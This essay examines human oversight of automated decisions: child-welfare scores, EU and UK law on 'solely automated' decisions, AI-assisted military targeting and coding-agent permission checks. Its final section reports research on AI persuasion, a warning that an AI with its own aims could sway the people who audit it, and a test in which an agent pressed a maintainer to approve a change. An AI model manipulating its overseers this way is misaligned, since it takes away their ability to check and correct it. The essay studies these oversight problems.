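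Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff opened an investigation in almost 60% of cases where the correct score was higher, and in about 30% of the others. The investigators who visited the families then offered services to more than half of the first group, compared with 15% of the second. Staff apparently recognised risks that the displayed score understated.

Staff were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. The software gave the highest-risk families a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave such a family uninvestigated. They left 43% of the families labelled by mistake uninvestigated, but also 34% of all labelled families. If every override of a correct label were an error, overriding at these rates would improve decisions only if the labels were right no more than a little over half the time.

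Staff were not necessarily wrong to override a score labelled correct. The label means only that the software calculated the score as designed, not that the call warranted an investigation. Staff had heard the caller's allegation and could decide that it did not describe abuse, even if the family had a troubled history.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why staff resisted the wrong scores. They could still look up the original records, where the missing information was correct. They had learned to assess calls before the software arrived. The score also came without an explanation. An explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might equally have persuaded staff not to read the records. Workers who have never done the job without a score may be worse at noticing when it is wrong.

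Two randomised trials have tested whether such scores help. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports one that covered 4,681 children in a Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about six social workers decided which families to investigate. For randomly chosen families, they could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would enter foster care within two years. Hospital visits for injuries were 29% lower among children whose scores the teams could see, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

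The teams investigated high-scoring children no more often than before, so following the score does not explain this result. Their notes suggest that the score saved them from piecing together a family's history, so they paid more attention to the new allegation. The software did not use that allegation. A child with no history but a clear report of sexual abuse would get a low score, yet state law requires an investigation. Amin and colleagues' model predicts that people and software will do well together when they have different information, as they did here.

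Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran the other trial, with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score provided more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and those children's families were later reported for maltreatment less often. The researchers found no sign that the scores widened racial gaps.

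Both trials show that people do better with a score than without one. In neither trial did the software decide alone for a randomly chosen group, so they can't show that people with a score do better than the score alone. Grimon and Mills estimated what the algorithm might have achieved under favourable assumptions. The teams appeared to do as well as the algorithm or better, but the estimate was imprecise.

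### Handing over only the difficult cases

An office can use selective handoff, in which the system sends the operator only the cases where its confidence is low. Learning to defer is one form of this. In the fact-checking experiment, policies of this kind did better than having people judge every statement.

The radiology researcher Pranav Rajpurkar has proposed a similar division of labour. In a study of 227 radiologists described in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, radiologists read chest X-rays no better on average with help from an AI, because they gave its output too little weight. Rajpurkar would let the AI read the X-rays for which its confidence is high, leave the others to radiologists, and show them the AI's output only when they are unsure. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided the work in advance, and the average gain across them (g = 0.22) could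 easily be due to chance.

Choosing which cases the operator should decide is difficult because those that are hard for the system may also be hard for the operator. Suppose a benefits system is confident about 800 of 1,000 claims and gets 97% of them right, but gets only 65% of the other 200 right.

| Who decides the 200 uncertain claims | Correct among the 800 | Correct among the 200 | Overall accuracy |
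|---|---|---|---|
| The system | 776 | 130 | 90.6% |
| An officer who is right about 75% of them | 776 | 150 | 92.6% |
| An officer who is right about 60% of them | 776 | 120 | 89.6% |

An officer who is right about 85% of ordinary claims could belong in either of the last two rows. To find out which, the office must know how often she is right about the uncertain claims, including those she paid. If the system learns only from investigations of suspicious claims, its data will give a distorted picture of both its own errors and the officer's.

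Confident mistakes are a more serious problem. When the Allegheny fault turned a family's history into zeros, the software could not detect that anything was missing. If it had decided all the low-scoring cases itself, staff would never have seen some of the families whose wrong scores they overrode. The woman whose records show two addresses because she fled a violent partner might likewise get a high fraud score and no human review. An office can guard against this by sending officers a random sample of the cases the system is confident about, along with every case that has missing or contradictory records, whatever its score.

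Sending an officer only difficult claims may also change her skills. She no longer has ordinary claims to compare them with, and she may gradually forget how to handle the ordinary ones. If her skills change, the office will have to measure her accuracy again and retrain the software that decides which claims to send her.

### Protection without a person on every case

*A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), by the American law professor Aziz Huq, considers whether people should have a legal right to have a human decide their case. Huq examined arguments based on accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, individual judgement, and harm to others, and concluded that none of them justifies a general right. He proposed "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. As well as statistical calibration, this would require the state to build due process, privacy and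 equal treatment into its systems, and people should be able to enforce these standards in court.

A claimant with this right could challenge the software's error rates or the data behind it, which would do more for other claimants than having one officer look at her file again. But she would probably need an expert witness and access to the system to prove her case. The right also wouldn't help a claimant whose case a good system got wrong. She would still need a way to show the mistake, such as a hearing before the refusal takes effect.

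In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. He argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies give false reassurance and help agencies and suppliers escape blame. He proposed making the institution, rather than the operator, responsible for the main safeguard. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it for the decision and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would review this justification, and the agency could adopt the system only with democratic approval.

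Green's argument against relying on operators is not an argument for automation. A review could conclude that the office should not use the software at all, which no officer can decide by overriding one claim at a time. To count its officer as a safeguard, the office would have to find out how many wrong outputs she catches and how many right ones she rejects. A single review at the start would not be enough, because those rates and the system's accuracy will change, and faults such as Allegheny's appear only in use.

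### What accuracy leaves out

Counting correct decisions treats every error as equally bad. Suppose the software refuses 1,000 claims, 900 of them rightly. The officer from the first example reverses 40 of the 100 wrongful refusals but also approves 45 fraudulent claims, so she makes five more errors than she corrects. But if refusing an honest claimant does three times as much harm as paying a dishonest one, she prevents 120 units of harm and causes 45. By that measure the office should keep her, at least until the system gets much better.

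Researchers must also choose what counts as the right answer. The Colorado software predicts whether the agency will take a child into foster care, which depends partly on the agency's own decisions. If the agency had been too quick to remove the children of poor families, the software could predict its removals very accurately and reproduce the same mistake. Grimon and Mills avoided this problem by using hospital records to measure injuries. Such independent measures are rare. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies and found that most of them measured short-term performance on a task, not what happened to patients.

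A judge who is lenient towards a 19-year-old because of his age may know that he is likely to reoffend. A study that judges decisions only by reoffending will count hers as a mistake. If the court wants youth to count in a defendant's favour, it could write that into the rule that turns risk scores into sentences, and the software could then apply it. Until someone does, following the software would end this leniency without anyone having decided to end it.

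## When a score counts as the decision in law

A law that reserves serious decisions for people has to define when a person has made one. Otherwise a benefits office could let its software decide every claim and employ someone to click "approve".

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, legislation and explicit consent. But the GDPR defines neither "decision" nor "solely", so it is unclear how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as solely automated, and on the most literal reading one click is enough.

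In guidelines finalised in February 2018, European data protection authorities said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, warned that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The ICO also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system.

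### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring company, predicts whether someone will repay a loan from the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the decisions.

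The data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision. The Court examined three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The Court interpreted the word broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay.
2. The decision must be based solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA was profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate a person, and the Wiesbaden court's question already described the scoring as automated.
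3. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that when the score is too low, the bank refuses the loan in almost all cases.

The Court concluded that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself the decision. SCHUFA had therefore made an automated decision before the bank's employees opened the application, so the Court did not need to ask what they did with it.

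The Court also reasoned that if the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind it, because that duty falls on whoever makes the automated decision. The bank generally couldn't explain the score either, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by having one produce the scores and another act on them.

The Court treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person affected never invokes it. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the exceptions, and the Court left it to the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether German law provided one. They had serious doubts, because the relevant provision regulates how businesses use scores but not how agencies produce them.

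The judgment gives no figure for how strongly a lender must rely on a score. As Verfassungsblog points out, the outcome depended on the factual finding that low scores almost always led to refusal. The outcome might differ for a bank that reads its applicants' payslips and lends to a third of those with low scores. The same score could then be a decision at one bank and only a piece of information at another. A credit agency can't tell which it is producing by examining its own software, so it has to find out how lenders use its scores.

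### What the decision subject can demand to know

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court ruled on what a company must tell someone about an automated decision. A mobile telephone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had automatically assessed her as unable to afford it. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that indicated very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal seems to have reached the opposite result. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, even though the agency had provided no further information since the ruling.

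She went back to court, and the judges in Vienna appointed an expert. He thought the agency should disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He thought it should also list other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the agency had applied the same rule to everyone.

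The Court of Justice held that a formula, or a detailed description of every step, would not be a sufficient explanation, because it would be neither concise nor intelligible. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

For example, a telephone company might require 50 points. An applicant has 44 because she lost eight for moving house in the past two years. If the company tells her, "We would have accepted you if you had lived at your address for two years," she knows what counted against her and can check it if she remembers when she moved. If the system relied on a less familiar record, such as an old debt, she might also need to see the entry. The Court treats access to the data as a separate right, so she can ask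 for both the explanation and the data.

A company cannot withhold this information simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

Companies owe this explanation to the decision subject, not to the operator. But if a fraud officer has to write the refusal letter and her screen shows only a score of 60%, she can't explain the refusal or notice that a standard explanation is wrong. If the software sent its explanation directly to the claimant, the claimant could know more about the case than the officer who reviews it.

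### What the AI Act requires for operators

The EU's AI Act deals with the operator directly. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, inform decisions about dismissing workers, or help public authorities decide who is entitled to essential benefits. Under Article 13, suppliers must design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Suppliers must also provide instructions that cover the system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people.

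Article 14 concerns the people who oversee a system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- choose not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

The organisation must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A person must be able to intervene, but the Act does not generally require a human to make the final decision on every output. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two people must normally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it.

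These duties were due to apply to credit, employment and benefits systems from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that have their own safety legislation, such as toys, the new date is 2 August 2028. In the meantime, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main EU rule on automated decisions about a person's loan or job.

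### Showing enough evidence without showing everything

An officer who must be able to override a score needs evidence, but data minimisation limits what she may see. These requirements conflict less than they appear to, because much of the information Articles 13 and 14 require is about the system, not claimants. An office can teach its officers that the model misreads yearly rents or performs poorly for self-employed people without showing them anybody's records.

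The officer does need personal data to judge a particular claim. The GDPR allows her to see what is necessary for that, so the office should work out which records she needs to check an output. If a claim scored 60% because the rent exceeds the income, her first screen could show those two entries and the pages they came from, so she can spot a wrongly entered rent without reading the claimant's medical letters. If the entries are not enough, she can open more of the file, and the office can log what she opened.

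This arrangement works only if the officer can open further records when she thinks she needs them. If the software controls access, it also controls whether she sees evidence that its output is wrong. She must be able to open relevant records that the model did not use, because a letter outside the model's input may contain the fact that clears a claimant.

### The British test

Since 5 February 2026, the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has defined a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling determined the decision. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it lets the government, with Parliament's approval, specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement.

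In the EU, a significant decision without human involvement is unlawful unless an exception applies. Under the Act, UK organisations may now make most such decisions if they inform the decision subject and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records. For most British companies, the test therefore determines whether they must provide safeguards rather than whether they may automate the decision.

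The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets out what meaningful involvement requires. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where her review can affect the outcome
- have the ability to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
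- take account of the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should check every decision, because a decision nobody checks has no human involvement. An organisation that reviews only a random sample may learn a great deal about its software's errors, but the rest of its decisions are still automated. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement. The organisation should also keep a record of what the reviewer did.

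The timing of a human review affects its legal role. In *What are the ADM safeguards?*, the ICO distinguishes human involvement, which takes place before the decision, from human intervention, which a person can request afterwards. An automated decision is therefore still automated even if the organisation promises to review complaints about it.

The ICO's guidance can be fairly generous to employers. In one example, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has repeatedly been late, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. The records are simple, so even a short review could be genuine.

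The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives another example, in which an insurer uses people's social media posts to infer how safely they drive. Producing the risk score is profiling, and setting the premium from it without meaningful human involvement is the automated decision. After the SCHUFA judgment, an EU court might treat the score itself as the decision. This makes little difference if the insurer produces its own scores, but it matters if the insurer buys them from someone else. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA judgment but don't have to follow it, because it came after Brexit.

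Organisations often overestimate how much their staff contribute to decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many employers told the regulator their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, when there was often no meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also found that organisations interpret the requirement inconsistently. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says it plans to use the guidance in preparing a statutory code of practice. In November, Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described the code as forthcoming.

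The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. It treats their decisions as "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an official could have clicked "reject", even if the official read nothing. The police are subject to the ordinary definition but may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, if they reconsider the decision as soon as practicable with meaningful human involvement.

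### Uber and the Dutch criteria

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making unlawful automated decisions and giving drivers too little information about profiling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* that it was the second-largest fine ever under European privacy law.

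Uber's software suspended drivers who had low ratings or were flagged for suspected fraud, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low, as Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains. The deactivations took place between 2018 and 2022 without any human review, according to Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Uber has appealed the fine.

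A decision is harder to classify when a company does have reviewers. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved in these decisions, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

The Dutch authority's draft guidance on meaningful human intervention, published in March 2025, groups its criteria under people, technology and design, process, and governance. The reviewer must be competent and free to disagree, and the organisation must also consider whether she has enough time, whether the screen steers her towards the software's answer, when in the process she intervenes, and who checks that the arrangement works. The ICO's list mostly describes what the reviewer must be able to do, so the Dutch criteria are more useful to an organisation whose reviewers are well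 qualified but overworked.

### American rules

California's privacy regulator has its own test, in rules that took effect on 1 January 2026. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions, including those about jobs and housing. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If nobody meets this test, the business must notify people before it uses the technology on them, explain it on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. It need not offer an opt-out, for example, if people can appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

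In September 2026 California also adopted a law on firing workers by AI alone. A rule about decisions made by AI "alone" has the same weakness as a rule about "solely" automated decisions, because an employer can try to avoid it by having a manager approve whatever the software recommends.

State laws on health insurance partly address this by specifying who must make the decision. In California, since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. Insurers may use AI in the review, but it must take account of the patient's own clinical circumstances and may not rely solely on data about groups. In Arizona, since July 2026, a medical director must personally review such a refusal and exercise independent judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas goes further and, since September 2025, has barred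 the companies and staff who review treatment requests from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, wholly or partly.

A medical qualification doesn't guarantee a proper review. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to help refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of the process. If the figure is right, the doctors can't have read the patients' records, and a law requiring only a doctor's approval wouldn't have made them do so.

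Australia will avoid some of this difficulty from 10 December 2026, when organisations will have to disclose in their privacy policies any program that has a substantial and direct part in a significant decision. A program can qualify if it is a key factor in a decision made by a person, according to Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026). Adding a token reviewer won't remove this duty. But disclosure in a privacy policy helps a decision subject much less than a right to contest the decision would.

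### Twenty seconds and 99% agreement

Suppose a delivery company uses software to give each of its drivers a fraud score, based on location records and customers' complaints. Each year the software recommends dismissing 1,000 drivers. A reviewer sees the driver's name, the score and the recommendation, but not the records. Her job description gives her full authority to reject any recommendation. She spends 20 seconds on each case and approves 990 dismissals.

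Her 99% rate of agreement does not prove that she is rubber-stamping. If the software were right about 990 of the drivers, a perfect reviewer would agree with it just as often. But suppose the scores are calibrated and average 85%, so about 150 of the drivers are innocent. Even if all ten of her rejections were right, she would have approved the dismissal of about 140 innocent people. A regulator should therefore compare her rate of agreement with the software's error rate.

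Twenty seconds is sometimes enough for a review. In that time a reviewer can confirm that a driver's licence has expired, but she can't establish whether a gap in his location record means that he stole a parcel or drove through a tunnel. This reviewer couldn't establish that even in an hour, because she can't see the location record.

| Test | Does her review count? | Consequence for the company |
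|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not, because she considers none of the underlying data | The dismissals are unlawful unless an exception applies |
| Dutch criteria | No, because she lacks both evidence and time | The same, since these criteria interpret the GDPR |
| UK Act and the ICO's draft guidance | No, for the same reason as under the GDPR | It may automate the dismissals if it provides the safeguards |
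| California's privacy rules | No, because she analyses nothing except the output | It must give notice, explain the technology on request, and offer an opt-out or a human appeal |
| The UK's test for its intelligence services, if it applied | Yes, because she has an opportunity to reject | The dismissals would not count as entirely automated |

In the EU, the drivers could also rely on the SCHUFA judgment to argue that the score is itself the decision, since it leads to dismissal 99% of the time. The company might reply that SCHUFA and the bank were separate businesses, and that the Court wanted to prevent a gap in protection that does not arise when one company both produces the score and acts on it. This is a reasonable reading of the judgment, but it would probably not help the company, because if the reviewer's approval is only a token gesture, the dismissal is a solely automated decision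 regardless of who produced the score.

The company would then need an exception, and would probably claim that automated dismissal is necessary for its contracts with drivers. That claim would be hard to defend, because a 15-minute review of each case would take 250 hours a year, or less than seven weeks of one person's work. From December 2027, the AI Act would also require the company to give the reviewer the training, authority and support to oversee the system properly.

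Some US states limit how insurers can use software to refuse medical treatment. In California, a qualified health professional must make the decision. In Arizona, a medical director must review the refusal and cannot base it on the software's score alone. In Texas, insurers cannot use software to make the refusal.

The delivery company could make the review meaningful by training the reviewer, showing her the location records and complaints behind each score, letting her question the driver, and giving her the 15 minutes. She should note what she checked and why she agreed or disagreed. If the software was nearly always right, she might still approve 990 of the 1,000 dismissals, but her notes would show she had made the decisions herself.

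## Human approval of fast and persuasive AI systems

A delivery company that dismisses 1,000 drivers a year can spend 15 minutes on each case. Careful review is much harder when software produces cases faster than people can read them. At ten minutes each, one officer would need 97.5 hours, or more than two and a half working weeks, to review the benefits office's 585 flags. At 20 seconds each, she would need only 3.25 hours, but she could read little more than a name and a score for each case.

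Faster software can shorten reviews without anyone deciding to shorten them. Suppose the office starts screening 10,000 claims a day. To spend ten minutes on each flag, it would need 13 officers working seven and a half hours a day. If it has only two, they can spend about 90 seconds on each flag. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, real authority then passes to the system. The officers may also make worse decisions in the time they have. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an eight-month study at an American technology company, where generative AI raised productivity but also brought mental fatigue and weaker decisions.

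The office could instead ask its officers for fewer approvals. Of the 585 flagged claims, 100 score 60%, and these include 60 of the 90 frauds. One officer could spend ten minutes on each of these 100 claims and finish in under 17 hours. The office would have to pay the other 485 claims without review, although 30 are fraudulent, or make those claimants wait. Both options have drawbacks, but nobody would lose a benefit because of a 20-second review.

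### Target selection

Armed forces have the same problem, with far worse consequences. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli army used to mark suspected militants in Gaza. Longreads (2024) reproduces a passage in which an unnamed source describes spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence.

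According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), +972 put Lavender's error rate at 10%. The system wrongly marked people who had the same name as a Hamas member or had inherited someone's telephone number. Checking the target's sex would reveal such a mistake only if the wrongly marked person was a woman. If the 10% figure is right, about 100 of every 1,000 marked targets would be the wrong people, and most of them would pass the check.

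The Israeli military disputes this account. It called the system's output advisory, and The Conversation quotes its statement that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of each target. Both accounts could be partly true, since officers under pressure may not follow a written rule. The 20-second figure is one person's recollection of their own practice, not an average. But another Israeli intelligence source told the news site Middle East Eye that having a human review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

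The United States used AI on a larger scale in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. American forces relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports and proposes targets. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports more than 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. After three weeks the pace was still 300 to 500 targets a day, according to an estimate in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

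The public figures for this war show how few people did the work, but not how long they spent checking each target. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in an interview quoted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq had taken 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is a fall from at least 50 hours of work per target to less than two and a half minutes. Sankar was promoting his company's product, so he may have overstated the difference.

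NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* describes an American military goal of identifying 1,000 objects as friend or foe within an hour. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, which relays American press investigations, reports that 20 people now do work that once took 2,000 analysts. If 20 people divided the 1,000 objects among themselves, each would have 72 seconds per object. These reports show that the armed forces want to work at a pace that leaves very little time for review. They don't prove that anyone approved a strike in a minute, and planners may have studied many of the Iranian sites for years before the war.

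### What the US directive requires

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets out American policy on autonomous weapons. Designers must ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The screen must be easy for trained operators to understand and must make clear which actions they perform and which the weapon performs. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or prompt the operator for further input.

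The directive does not require a person to approve each target. Three senior officials must approve a fully autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive does not explain what level of judgement is appropriate or who decides. An official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

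A more basic limitation is that the directive applies only to weapons. Software that recommends 1,000 targets but does not fire may therefore fall outside it, even if the people who fire nearly always follow the recommendations. The Court of Justice closed a similar gap in the SCHUFA case by treating the score as the decision. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* similarly proposes treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system.

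In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but officials were still reviewing it in late September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*. The article, which relays a Washington Post report, also describes UN negotiations in Geneva that month, where the United States and Russia had a draft provision removed that would have required a person to verify targets identified by AI before an attack.

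In April the Pentagon had also revised its internal guidance on choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new version describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That could mean moving from step five to step six on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. At step six, an attack would go ahead if the operator had too little time to review the target and did nothing. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

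Only continued monitoring could show how well such operators catch errors. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned officials responsible for ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

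### The dispute between Anthropic and the government

Maven's users could question it in ordinary language through Claude, Anthropic's language model. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States, and that the Pentagon then took coercive measures against the company. Hours before the bombing of Iran began, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and called it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued the government twice.

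The Pentagon nevertheless kept using Claude in the war because it depended on the model too heavily to remove it at once. According to Money.bg, Claude recommended targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. This did not breach the restriction on fully autonomous weapons as long as a person approved each strike. The two sides were therefore arguing about whether a person must take part in the decision to fire. Requiring this does not settle how many targets the person has to approve in an hour, or what information they can see when approving them.

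### Permission requests from coding agents

The Pentagon's rules on human approval are more explicit for software than for weapons. Since September 2026, a person has had to review and approve any AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Experience with coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) suggests that people can quickly start giving such approvals out of habit.

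Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

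Most of the commands were probably harmless. To find out what users would miss, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. (The command never ran.) It also gave the same commands to auto mode, software that blocks actions it classifies as risky. Anthropic's totals imply these results:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
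|---|---|---|
| The tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| The tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have caught 89.6%, so the human check would have added almost nothing. Testers also became less likely to block dangerous commands during a session, blocking about 17% early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

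Anthropic ran the test itself and published these figures to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files a bad command might delete. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it does not measure how often auto mode blocks harmless ones. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

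Users paid more attention when Claude Code asked them to approve a plan for a whole task, and they rejected 39% of these plans. Some probably just disliked the plan, so the figure doesn't measure how many dangers they caught. But plans come up less often than commands and are easier to compare with what the user wanted. An office might likewise get more from an officer by asking her one substantial question about a claim than by making her click "approve" at every step.

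### When the system argues its case

An approver with enough time may still make a bad decision if the system is good at persuading her. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. British volunteers rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

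The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They helped choose the topics, researched them for about eight hours on average and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Debaters who then spent eight hours studying and practising against the AI still did worse than it. In a separate experiment on charity donations, AI raised more than three times as much as professional fundraisers, measured against the same kind of unrelated chat.

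The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount it wrote. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The limit cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved.

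False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Volunteers were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of its claims were inaccurate. Checking 37 claims at one minute each would have taken more than twice as long as the conversation.

The AI's effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time the researchers questioned people again five to ten months later. This is reassuring for elections that are months away, but less so for approvals, because an officer may sign a refusal within minutes of reading the argument for it.

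Unlike a benefits officer, the volunteers were discussing political opinions, with no file to consult and no duty to check anything. Knowing more about the issue reduced the AI's advantage over human persuaders only slightly, from 7.0 points to 5.4, but an officer who can look up a tax record might resist better. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with aims of its own could use persuasion to influence the people who audit it. *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (Neely, 2026) describes a test, reported by the UK AI Security Institute in 2026, in which an agent pressed a software maintainer to approve a change and the maintainer refused.

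These results are a reason to restrict some systems to narrow outputs, such as a probability or a choice from a fixed list. A page of argument for refusing a claim can contain dozens of assertions, any of which may sway the officer before she has checked it, while a probability such as "60%" is a single assertion. If the system can send her only "pay", "refuse" or "investigate", it cannot flatter her or overwhelm her with details.

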